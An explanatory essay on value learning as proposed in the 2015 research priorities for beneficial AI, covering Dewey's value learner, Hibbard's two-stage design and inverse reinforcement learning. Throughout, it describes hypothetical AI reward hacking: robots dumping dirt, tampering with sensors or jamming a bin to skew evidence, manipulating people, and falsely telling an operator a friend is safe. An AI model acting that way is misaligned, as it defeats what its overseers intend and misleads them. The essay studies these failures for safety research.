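# Learning goals from people: the 2015 research priorities' long-term answer to wrongly specified AI goals

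## What the 2015 research priorities said about goals

Designers usually write down the goal of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in advance. The system may then do what they wrote but not what they wanted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposed research on value learning as a long-term answer to this problem. In value learning, a machine works out what people want while it runs, using evidence such as their behaviour. The paper was written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was then president of the Future of Life Institute.

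Russell and colleagues use several technical terms without defining them. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, or to every complete history of the world. An agent with a utility function chooses so as to make the average of that number, weighted by the probability of each possible outcome, as high as possible. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of those numbers over time. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between what the designer wrote down or assumed and what people want or what is true.

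### The draft, the open letter and the article

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (January 2015) had a draft ready by 23 January, under the same title as the finished article. The Future of Life Institute attached the priorities document to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter*, which called for research to make sure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed it, among them Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stephen Hawking. The letter never mentions value learning, so the signatures are little evidence of support for it. The finished article came out in the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*.

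*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, by contributors at the Future of Life Institute, is a much longer companion. The Institute's web page for the survey (2016) lists 25 January 2016 as the date it was first published there. The text is probably older, since it contains an appeal to potential grantees and the January draft's wording on value learning. The Institute ran its first round of grants in 2015, which totaled $6.5 million for 37 researchers, according to its page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

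### Building the system right and building the right system

Russell and colleagues sort the ways an AI system can fail into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). Wrongly specified goals are a validity problem. Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns what people can do once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

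Verification had achieved real successes by 2015. Gerwin Klein and colleagues had mathematically checked seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, against a formal specification. AI systems are harder to verify, because a robot operates in a world its designer only partly knows, while ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings the programmer knows. Learning systems are harder still. Russell and colleagues note that the available guarantees for learning algorithms mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, and that even there they require prohibitive amounts of data. This difficulty also affects any scheme in which the machine learns its goal.

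The 2015 research priorities give a verification theorem for an agent the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." An agent with such a proof can still turn out badly. Suppose a car is proven to always stop short of an obstacle (ψ) if the road is dry (φ). On ice the proof doesn't apply, and the car may hit the obstacle. It may also stop short of the obstacle by sliding into a ditch, which satisfies ψ but is still a bad outcome. The failure of φ is again to blame, since on a dry road satisfying ψ would have done no harm.

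Even when the assumption φ holds, the requirement ψ can be wrong. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. If someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

Some invented numbers show why dumping dirt and cleaning it up again is the best policy under the robot's reward function. Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt and the robot gets one point per gram collected. Cleaning the room once and stopping earns 100 points. Each time the robot dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, it earns another 100, so ten cleanings earn 1,000. The robot has no bug and its planning is flawless. Russell and colleagues say that the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. If the reward function instead takes away one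 point per minute for each gram on the floor, dumping 100 grams loses the robot up to 100 points for every minute the dirt lies there, so the best policy is to clean the room once and stop.

The repair helps but is incomplete. A machine that maximises floor cleanliness could also do well by shutting the dog out of the room, and a designer who didn't think of the dump action may not think of the dog either. It is also a little arbitrary to locate the error only in ψ. Collecting as much dirt as possible is a good goal for a vacuum cleaner that can't empty itself, so the same error could equally be described as a false assumption about the environment, that dirt only ever moves from the floor into the machine.

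Russell and colleagues say that verifying the specification too would not catch such errors. A proof that ψ leads to good behaviour would need a formal definition of "good behaviour", but nobody has formalised "beneficial" or "desirable" outside the specification. Software engineers face a milder version of this problem, since writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

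For the near term, the 2015 research priorities propose deciding what good behaviour means one application at a time. For example, ethicists and computer scientists might together write simplified rules for a self-driving car in an emergency, and would have to consider how much computation the rules need. The priorities cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's argument that an ethical standard is of little use in a safety-critical situation if the machine can't compute it in time, so designers may have to settle for an approximation that takes less computation.

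### Three lines of long-term work

The long-term agenda concerns systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues do not predict when such systems will arrive. Their case for the research assumes only that the probability is not negligible, and they compare the work to insuring a house that will probably never burn down. Failures of validity do more harm as systems gain power and autonomy, and they suggest three lines of research on validity.

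The 2015 research priorities include theoretical and experimental work on how learned concepts generalise. A system that learns a high-level human concept from examples will have to apply it in circumstances radically unlike those examples, and the aim is to find out when that works and when it fails. If a machine could learn some concepts reliably, designers could use them to define its tasks and limits. According to the paper, little work existed on the topic.

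Another research area is the foundations of reasoning and decision-making. How should an agent decide when its computing power is limited? How should it reason about an environment that contains the agent itself, or allow for correlations between its behaviour and other agents'? How should it handle uncertainty about the logical consequences of its beliefs? Better answers might make very capable systems more predictable, whatever their goals.

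The last line of work is value learning, and the entire case for it takes eight sentences.

### From written preferences to learned ones

The argument starts with agents that "act autonomously and powerfully across many domains". People can debate and settle rules for one domain, such as driving, but doing the same for every domain at once "may not be practical". This makes it difficult to align a powerful system's values with human values. Russell and colleagues cite a 2014 report on this subject, *The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

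Russell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Nobody knows how to produce even a literal version. If someone did, they think the result would be highly unsatisfactory, because legislators write laws on the assumption that people will interpret them flexibly, case by case. The example is well chosen because a legal code is probably the most sustained attempt any society has made to write down how people should behave, and it still depends on judges and officials to supply much that the text leaves out.

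If writing the goal out fails, the designer could instead reward the machine for good behaviour. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Russell and colleagues expect this to run into something like Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The machine receives its reward as a signal, and a sufficiently sophisticated agent may find that the surest way to get a high signal is to manipulate or take control of whatever produces it. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points from a dirt sensor might tamper with the sensor instead of cleaning. Russell and colleagues credit this worry to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

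Russell and colleagues write that these difficulties motivate research on engineering systems "that can learn or acquire values at run time". This is only a reason to research such systems, since problems with the two other options don't show that this one would work. In particular, the 2015 article does not explain why a machine that learns its goal would gain less from tampering with its evidence than a reward-maximiser gains from tampering with its reward. The argument needs that step.

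They then name four routes:

- *Inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system infers someone's preferences by observing what that person does. They cite Russell's paper of 1998 and one by Andrew Ng and Russell of 2000.
- Methods with different assumptions about how the observed person thinks. The January draft labels these "preference learning", and the example in both versions is a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani that uses Gaussian processes, a statistical tool for estimating an unknown function together with the uncertainty about it.
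- Methods that take their inspiration from how human beings acquire ethical values. This one comes with no example and no citation.
- Indirect ways of specifying a goal, which Bostrom reviews in his book. Russell and colleagues place these further off, as "epistemically difficult" methods that could become viable as systems become more capable.

All four still require the designer to make choices, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a household robot considers just two goals that its owner might have, "collect dirt" and "have a clean floor". The *prior* is the probability that the robot gives each goal before it sees any evidence, in this case one half. The robot then watches the owner sweep up and put the dust in the bin. Its designer has told it that a person who wants a clean floor does this nine times in ten, while a person who wants to collect dirt does it one time in ten and otherwise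 tips the dust out to sweep it up again. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "clean floor" rises from 50% to 90%. If the designer had set the prior for "clean floor" at 1%, the same observation would have raised it to only about 8%. The owner's behaviour supplied the evidence, but the designer chose the two candidate goals, the prior, and the figures of nine in ten and one in ten.

### What changed between January and the final text

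The passage on value learning is nearly the same in the draft and in the article, but two revisions bear on the argument.

In the January version, the observed person was "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself". In the published version, the system observes "another rational or nearly rational actor". A reinforcement learner is still learning what brings reward, so its early behaviour can be poor, and an observer who knew this would give its early mistakes less weight. A rational or nearly rational actor already does about the best it can given what it wants, so an observer can infer its preferences more or less directly from its actions. The word "nearly" allows for mistakes but doesn't specify which ones or how many. The citations stayed the same, so Russell and colleagues were describing the same method differently. Still, how freely they changed the assumption about people suggests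 that in 2015 nobody had settled what it should be.

Value learning can be put in the form of Russell and colleagues' own theorem: if people act nearly rationally on their preferences (φ), then the machine comes to pursue those preferences (ψ). The requirement ψ is now short and sounds right, which no written list of preferences ever managed. But φ has become a claim about human psychology, and a false φ is the failure they describe before the vacuum cleaner example.

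The other revision adds a clause to the end of the law example. The January draft ends with the point that people apply the law flexibly. The article adds that these people "presumably, already embody the background value systems that artificial agents may lack". This makes the example considerably stronger, because a reader of the January draft could object that a clever enough machine would also learn to interpret the law flexibly. With the added clause, the machine's cleverness doesn't matter, because it would lack the values that guide the interpretation.

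### How central was the proposal?

Russell and colleagues present value learning as one possible remedy for wrongly specified goals. It comes last of the three lines of work on long-term validity, and they write that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach". They also plan at some length for the case in which validity fails. Under control they discuss corrigible systems, which do not resist when people try to shut them down or repurpose them, and under security they discuss containers for systems that might behave badly.

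The grants that followed also varied in approach. One researcher funded by the Future of Life Institute wanted to improve program synthesis, where a user briefly describes a goal and the computer finds a program to match. Such tools are "truthful rather than helpful". If a user asks for a word that starts with the letter a, the answer may be just "a". The researcher planned to model how users choose their examples so that the tool could infer what they meant, which is a small, practical case of learning a goal from a person. Another grantee proposed to do without a goal and base a system's behaviour on what a human operator would have done in its place.

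Reliable concepts would give designers a better vocabulary for writing goals, and sound decision theory would make a system pursue its goal more predictably, but somebody would still have to produce the goal. Value learning is the only one of the three lines of work with a proposal for where the goal's content could come from if nobody can write it down. That is a good reason to take the eight sentences on it more seriously than their place on the list suggests.

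They also leave out some obviously related work. Neither the draft nor the article cites Dewey's 2011 paper on value learners, although he co-wrote both. Value learners are agents that maximise expected utility over many candidate utility functions, weighted by how likely each one is given the evidence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which person and machine share the person's goal and only the person knows it, dates from 2016. The closest thing to it in the 2015 material is a one-line research question in the companion survey, on whether an agent's high uncertainty could work as a safety mechanism.

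### The drawbacks that the companion survey listed

The survey's contributors are more open about the drawbacks of learning. They ask whether designers should formulate ethics directly or have a machine learn it from human behaviour, brains and writings. They think direct formulation is enough for self-driving cars, but that it seems hard to specify ethics precisely enough for a superintelligence that acts freely in the world. However, people can't necessarily inspect a learned ethics, and it is prone to errors about context. It may also overfit, meaning that it matches the particular examples in the training data, accidents included, and fails on new ones. But they find it easier to reach an objective result by learning in limited domains, and they leave hybrids of the two approaches as an open question.

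Some of the questions apply however a machine gets its goals, including by learning them from people. People across the world hold inconsistent views about values, so somebody has to decide whose values the machine should learn, and when to make that decision. Another question is how much harm errors in what the machine has learned would cause, and the survey offers no method for answering it.

A goal may also depend on a concept that turns out to refer to nothing. Suppose an AI is built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but after reaching a complete scientific understanding of human beings, it concludes that souls don't exist. It is then unclear what the AI should do. The survey suggests that "the meaningfulness of human life" could turn out to be a similar case. It discusses this problem for goals that designers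 program in, but a machine that had accurately learned its goal from believers would face it too.

That leaves testing as the safeguard, and they acknowledge its limits. Courage and love are complex features of the world, and a simulation may lose most of what defines them. Real-world tests are slower and less varied. A superintelligent system would also have more actions and plans open to it than any system the testers could try out beforehand, so its ethics would have to generalise in a way that nobody could test in reality. The best option they can suggest is an elaborate simulated environment as ethically complex as the real world, but they point out that building it would first require replicating the true complexity of human values.

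## The case for learning goals from people

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) described a design for a machine that learns values, which it called a value learner. Dewey later co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, which recommended research on value learning. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, adapted the design in a 2014 book. Soares and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued at length for learned goals around the same time.

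The case for learning goals from people rests on two claims. The first is that nobody can write down a goal that stays safe when a very capable machine pursues it. The second is that a machine that treats its goal as something to learn can correct a mistake that a machine with a fixed goal would keep acting on.

### Why written goals fail

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. A definition like "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" doesn't help, because those words need definitions too, and eventually everything has to be defined in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses. Justice and freedom raise the same difficulty. In *Machines learning values*, a philosopher's defence of value learning, Petersen (2020)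 points out that philosophers can't even agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words.

The programmer could instead pick a sign of happiness that a computer can detect. Hibbard proposed this in 2001. A system would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and a more capable system would then act to maximise it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, replies that such a system would mostly build animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Suppose it has seven tonnes of material and earns one point per smiling figure, human or plastic. A hundred people weighing 70 kilograms each would earn 100 points, while 70,000 plastic figures weighing 100 grams each would earn 70,000. Only the number of figures affects the score, so the system would make them small and unable to feel in order to make more of them. Soares quotes Russell's more general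 point that a system whose objective leaves out some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares thinks patching the goal is a bad response, though a natural one. If the designer requires the smiles to come from real people, the machine can drug them. If the designer forbids drugs, the machine can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch closes one route, and the machine takes the best one that remains. The designer would have to think of every route in advance, and even small search programs find routes that nobody thought of. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby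 machines. A simulation containing only the features that the designers thought relevant would have missed this.

Soares accepts that a machine clever enough to do all this might also see what its designers meant, but denies that it would then care. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Understanding an intention doesn't give a machine a motive to carry it out, so somebody has to connect the two, and value learning is a proposal for doing so.

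Most of these examples involve a machine that pushes its score as high as the laws of physics allow. A machine that optimized less aggressively would do less damage with the same faulty goal, and Soares mentions "limited optimization" in a footnote as a promising direction. He also adopts, without arguing for it, Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human value is fragile, meaning that getting one dimension wrong could destroy nearly all of it. A reader who thinks a good future could survive a few errors will find the case against written goals weaker, though still fairly strong.

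Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds evidence that people don't know their own values well enough to write them down. He relies on a survey of the psychology literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. In one set of experiments, men chose which of two photographed women they preferred. The researchers then sometimes handed them the photograph they hadn't chosen, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. People's quick judgements can also differ from their considered ones, and recent experience shifts both.

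Hibbard argues for learning goals from people by analogy with translation. Linguists spent years writing rules for translating between languages, but programs built on those rules were not very accurate, because language has too many special cases. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better. Soares makes a similar comparison with recognising cats in video, which a trained system can do but nobody can do with handwritten rules. Both comparisons show that a machine can learn something that people can't spell out. They are less helpful on how to check the result, since a bilingual reader can tell whether a translation is right and anyone can tell whether a picture contains a cat, while checking whether a machine has learned the right values is part of the difficulty.

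### Dewey's route to the value learner

Dewey arrives at the value learner by starting from a reinforcement learner and changing one part of its formula at a time. At each stage the agent predicts what might follow from each action it could take now, scores the possibilities, and picks the action with the best average score. In slightly simplified notation, let *h* stand for a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes up to some fixed end point. Let P₁(*h* | *a*) be the probability of that history if the agent now takes action *a*, given its experience so far. A reinforcement learner picks the action that maximises

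$$\sum_h P_1(h \mid a)\,\big(r_1(h) + r_2(h) + \dots + r_m(h)\big)$$

where the *r* terms are the rewards it receives at each of the *m* steps. Dewey objects that an agent like this has one goal, which is to receive reward, so it has the incentive to take over the source of its reward that Russell and colleagues later warned about.

Dewey's first change is to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function U that the agent applies to the whole history:

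$$\sum_h P_1(h \mid a)\,U(h)$$

An agent with a utility function over histories computes its own score, by a rule the designer fixed in advance, instead of receiving it from outside. In Petersen's example, a reinforcement learner that earns reward when its camera shows huge piles of paperclips can tape a photograph of paperclips over the lens. An agent with a utility function over histories has no reason to do this if the function gives such histories a low number. But the designer now has to write the utility function, which brings back the whole difficulty of writing goals by hand.

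So Dewey replaces the single utility function with many:

$$\sum_h P_1(h \mid a) \sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

This is the value learner. The agent scores each possible history with every candidate U, and weights each score by the probability that this candidate is the right one, given everything that happens in that history. Nobody has to say which candidate is right, but the designer still has to provide quite a lot:

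- *The candidates.* These make up the hypothesis space, the set of goals that the agent can consider at all. A goal that is missing from the set gets no weight, whatever people do.
- *P₂, the rule of evidence.* It combines a prior for each candidate with a statement of what people would do or say if that candidate were right. Dewey's design can learn any utility function in the set, provided that somebody supplies this rule.
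- *P₁, the predictions.* The designer provides a method of learning about the world and some starting beliefs, and experience does the rest. The agent has to predict people as well as objects, since much of its evidence will come from people.
- *A common scale.* Multiplying one candidate's numbers by ten changes nothing about what that candidate prefers, but it makes the candidate count ten times as much in the average. Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon studied toy models of such agents in a note called *Loudness*, and Soares compares the difficulty to combining people's votes.

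The inner sum in Dewey's last formula depends only on *h*, so once the designer has fixed the candidates and the rule of evidence, it is a single utility function over histories. The value learner is therefore mathematically a special case of the agent with a fixed goal. Petersen turns this into a philosophical puzzle. Learning means correcting something against a standard, so if a machine corrects its final goal against a standard, that standard was its real final goal, and the machine never learned a final goal.

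Bostrom accepts the premise. He writes that in his own version, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". He compares the goal to maximising the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The designer fixes this description of the goal without supplying its content. The instruction never changes, but the machine's guesses about the contents can improve as it learns about the person who wrote them. In the meantime it would have little reason to do harm, since it would think the values in the envelope fairly likely to rule out harm.

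The candidate goals in Bostrom's version score possible worlds, while those in Dewey's score histories of the agent's actions and observations. The difference matters when two different worlds would look the same to the agent. Bostrom calls his version wildly intractable to compute, and so is Dewey's formula, which sums over every possible future and every candidate goal. Both define what a value learner would do, but an engineer would have to find a workable approximation.

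### What one observation can change

The robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example of how the formula works. Its owner wants either a clean floor (C) or as much dirt collected as possible (D). The robot can clean the room once and stop, or keep dumping the dirt and collecting it again. The designer has scored each plan under each goal.

| | If the owner wants C | If the owner wants D |
|---|---|---|
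| Clean once | 10 | 4 |
| Dump and re-collect | −5 | 10 |

Suppose the designer guesses badly and sets the prior for C at 0.1. Cleaning once is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and dumping is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5, so the robot dumps.

Now suppose the robot first sees the owner sweep up some crumbs and put them in the bin. According to its rule of evidence, an owner who wants C does this with probability 0.8 and one who wants D does it with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability, giving 0.08 for C and 0.18 for D, so the new probability of C is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Cleaning once is now worth 5.85 and dumping 5.38, so the robot cleans.

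The robot still assigns D more than twice the probability of C, but it changes its plan because one mistake loses more points than the other. Dumping when the owner wants C loses 15 points compared with cleaning, while cleaning when the owner wants D loses only 6 compared with dumping. Cleaning is therefore the better plan once the probability of C passes 2/7, or about 0.29, and the observation raises it just above that. If the rule of evidence had used probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, one observation would have raised C only to 0.21, and the robot would have kept dumping until it saw the owner sweep a second time.

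A robot with D as its fixed goal could watch the owner sweep every day for a year and would still dump. It might learn to predict the sweeping perfectly, but nothing in its design connects that prediction to its goal. Both robots start with the same mistaken belief about what the owner wants, but only the learner's design allows the owner's behaviour to correct it, which is the learner's main advantage.

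A learner also has a reason to observe before it acts. Suppose the robot can wait without penalty, see what the owner does with the crumbs, and then choose. There is a 26% chance that the owner will use the bin, in which case the robot will clean, and a 74% chance that the owner will do something else, in which case it will dump with more confidence. Waiting is worth 8.62 points on average, compared with 8.5 for dumping immediately. The gain is small because the robot starts out nearly sure of D, but the robot with the fixed goal gains nothing from waiting.

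This suggests that value learning might scale well. A wrongly specified goal does more harm in a more capable system, but a more capable value learner should also be better at working out what people want. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on an online forum where people discuss AI safety, calls it unusual among alignment techniques (ways of giving an AI the goals its designers intend) because it improves as capabilities increase. The entry adds that a learner would need to be very capable before the approach began to work at all. The argument also assumes that the rule of evidence points the machine at the right thing, since otherwise a more capable learner will find the wrong thing faster.

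### Why the learner wouldn't fake its evidence

Dewey's formula also gives the machine a reason not to tamper with its evidence, which is the step missing from the 2015 article's argument. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's pages on value learning, gives the example of an owner who keeps calling some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word, and would then be willing to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so it has no reason to trick the owner, which would only make the evidence less reliable.

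Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner can jam the lid of the bin so that the owner can't put crumbs in it. The owner would then fail to use the bin whichever goal is right, so a sound rule of evidence would leave the probability of C at 0.1, and the robot would gain nothing. But if the designer's rule depended only on whether the owner used the bin, it would treat a jammed lid like a free choice not to use it, with probability 0.2 under C and 0.8 under D. The probability of C would fall to about 0.03 and dumping would look worth 9.6 points. That is more than the robot can expect from acting honestly, so it would have a reason to jam the lid.

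Petersen calls this danger "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. The machine adjusts its idea of the goal until the goal is easy to achieve, whereas a wishful thinker adjusts beliefs to fit desires. He compares it to deciding that one never wanted grapes that are out of reach.

One reader of the reading group's summary doubted that a machine would keep clue and goal distinct after training. When someone trains a machine on the word "friendly", the word causes an action to count as a positive example, so a machine that learned to extort the word would fit the data just as well. Another reader replied that a machine with the right model treats the word as a consequence of the thing it aims for. Both are probably right. A value learner has no reason to fake its evidence if its rule for interpreting evidence accounts for faking, but Dewey's formula leaves it to the designer to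 supply such a rule.

### Hibbard's two stages

Hibbard saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Learning human values accurately takes powerful AI, but powerful AI is dangerous until it has learned them. His solution is to separate the learning from the acting.

The first-stage system only builds a model of the world, including people. It never acts, but a model built without observing any actions would be poor, so Hibbard adds many simple surrogate agents. Each talks with one person and never with other surrogates, so none can model society as a whole. The learning system observes all these conversations, as well as people's interactions with each other and the physical world. Hibbard proves that it will report its model accurately, because it scores a model only by how well it fits data already collected, which no report can change.

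An acting system then uses the finished model to score possible futures. For each future, it queries the model of each person for a rating between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings. The simulated people judge a very large number of particular situations, most of which the real people would never have thought of if asked to list their values. Nobody needs to understand how the model works inside, because the system only queries it and records the answers.

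In this simple form, the acting system could raise its score by altering people until they rated everything highly. Hibbard's remedy is to have future situations rated by a model of each person as they were before the system began to act. If the system later drugged someone, their altered opinions would not affect the rating, because the earlier version of the person does the rating and would presumably object to the drugging. This rules out that kind of tampering, but it holds people to their old opinions. The remedy also depends entirely on the model's accuracy, and Hibbard concedes that any learned model is an approximation. He gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot itself while drying its hair.

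### Inverse reinforcement learning

Neither Dewey nor Bostrom explains where the rule of evidence should come from, and the 0.8 and 0.2 in the vacuum example were invented. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) derives such a rule from a theory of how people act.

Engineers also had practical reasons to want robots to learn goals from people. Programming a robot's every step is laborious, so they often write a reward function instead and let the robot learn the steps by trial and error. But the reward function can be hard to write too. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot putting a peg in a hole using only camera images, a simple task that still needs a non-trivial reward function. If a person can do the task, the robot could perhaps work out the reward function by watching.

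Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and he and Ng gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL assumes that observed behaviour is the best possible and looks for a reward function that would make it so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the best behaviour. Ng and Russell had in mind using IRL to teach a machine a skill by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

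According to Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey, most work on IRL describes the observed person's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Ng and Russell attach a reward to each state, and a discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person takes action *a*₁ in each state, and the matrix P_{a₁} holds the transition probabilities for that action. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For all states together, the values V and rewards R therefore satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, which gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

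The person's behaviour is optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to more valuable states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proves this in a few lines. Every action in a given state earns the same immediate reward, so only the states that follow can make a difference. Putting the expression for V into this comparison gives the condition that Ng and Russell found. For every alternative action *a*,

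$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

The observer knows everything here except the reward function R. The reward functions that could explain the behaviour are exactly those that satisfy the condition.

Suppose the floor has two states, clean and dirty, and the owner has two actions. Sweeping always leads to a clean floor, and tipping the dust out always leads to a dirty one. The owner sweeps every time. The condition then reduces to R(clean) ≥ R(dirty). From watching alone, the observer can therefore reject every reward function that gives a dirty floor a higher reward than a clean one.

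But many rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's condition, including 1 for clean and 0 for dirty, 100 for clean and −3 for dirty, and 5 for both. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it in every problem, because if no state is better than any other, whatever the person does is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL, calls such solutions "silly", but the condition by itself can't exclude them, and watching the same owner sweep a thousand more times wouldn't help.

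Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. Their rule picks out functions under which the observed action beats the best alternative by the largest margin, summed over all states. Without a limit, this would favour ever larger rewards, so they cap the size of each one. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple functions that are zero in most states. The result is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

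In the floor example, the margin summed over both states is twice the difference between R(clean) and R(dirty). With a cap of 1, the rule picks 1 for clean and −1 for dirty. But if the penalty for each unit of reward is more than 2, it outweighs the gain and the rule picks zero everywhere again. The owner's sweeping established only that clean is at least as good as dirty. The selection rule determined that clean is better, and by how much. This may be harmless when a robot only needs to copy the sweeping, but it matters more when the robot has to weigh a clean floor against something else, such as the owner's sleep.

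Ng and Russell gave three algorithms, two of which require the observer to know the person's entire policy. The first handles a finite number of states with a separate reward for each, and the second handles infinitely many states by building the reward function from a fixed set of simpler functions. The third needs only a sample of recorded behaviour, which is all an observer of real people would have. The tests were small. In one, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid to reach a reward in the corner, and in another, a weak car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Ng and Russell chose the true reward in both tests, so they could check the results against it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm for sampled behaviour as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

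Later methods used probabilities instead of requiring perfect behaviour. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published a Bayesian version, which starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on each observed action. Like Dewey's value learner, it keeps a probability for each function that fits instead of picking one. The update depends on how likely a person with a given goal is to take a given action, which is commonly modelled with Boltzmann rationality. In this model the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, so people usually choose better actions and sometimes choose worse ones. A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a closely related formula from the principle of maximum entropy, by assuming as little as possible about the behaviour beyond what the data show.

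These versions supply the missing basis for the 0.8 in the vacuum example. A Boltzmann owner with two options puts the crumbs in the bin 80% of the time if the bin is better by about 1.4 units, on a scale that also reflects how reliably the owner chooses well. The 0.8 then follows from a theory about the owner rather than a guess, though the theory could be wrong about how the owner makes mistakes.

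### What Soares thought was still missing

Soares is one of the strongest advocates of value learning and one of the more exacting critics of the methods available at the time. He writes that other safety measures exist to prevent disaster, whereas value learning "could enable success". According to *New report*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, his report was the last of six setting out the institute's research agenda. Most of his report is about unsolved problems. He starts with a simple learner trained on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, then asks what would go wrong.

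The training data will be ambiguous. Soares retells an old parable about a program that learned to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did very well, even on pictures held back for testing, but failed on new ones. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to recognise brightness. A value learner could make the same kind of mistake. If its examples are happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the rule "things shaped like people that claim to be happy are good" fits all the data, and would again favour the animatronic figures. The people preparing the data could easily leave out low-rated smiling robots, because it would never occur to them that the learner needed such examples.

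Soares wants a learner to notice where its data leave its goal unclear, and to ask. But the data leave an enormous number of things unclear, most of them trivial. A machine might ask about wind patterns and differences in elevation first, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether people need brains. People can easily tell that the question about brains is the important one. Soares doesn't know how to give a machine that ability, and suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples.

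The machine's model of the world will also change as it learns. Soares illustrates this with a system whose goal is to make diamond. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon. Every outcome now scores the same, except in the very improbable case that the old physics was right after all, so the system devotes all its efforts to that possibility.

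The Future of Life Institute survey raised a similar worry about souls, which might turn out not to exist. The diamond case is in a way more awkward, because diamond does exist, and any chemist could explain that a nucleus with six protons is the carbon the designers meant. Soares hopes a system could return to its original examples each time its model improved and work out again what the labels referred to. He thinks this approach is promising but that formalising it will take new ideas.

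A system with a good model of people might already contain the answers to many of these questions. It could presumably predict that people care more about brains than about breezes. Soares considers a system that labels part of its world model as "the operator", extracts the operator's preferences from that part, and acts on them. He calls this "do what I mean" and regards IRL as an early example.

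He doesn't think that IRL, as it then stood, captured the whole problem. An operator might have a friend who needs to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on the operator's comfort, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the machine will observe a safe friend in both cases, and a more comfortable life in the second. A machine that has learned the operator's preferences over observations should therefore choose the second, although nearly anyone who knew the facts would choose the first. Scoring worlds instead of histories, as Bostrom does, avoids this mistake in principle, but a learner still has to work out what a person wants for a world that the person sees only in part.

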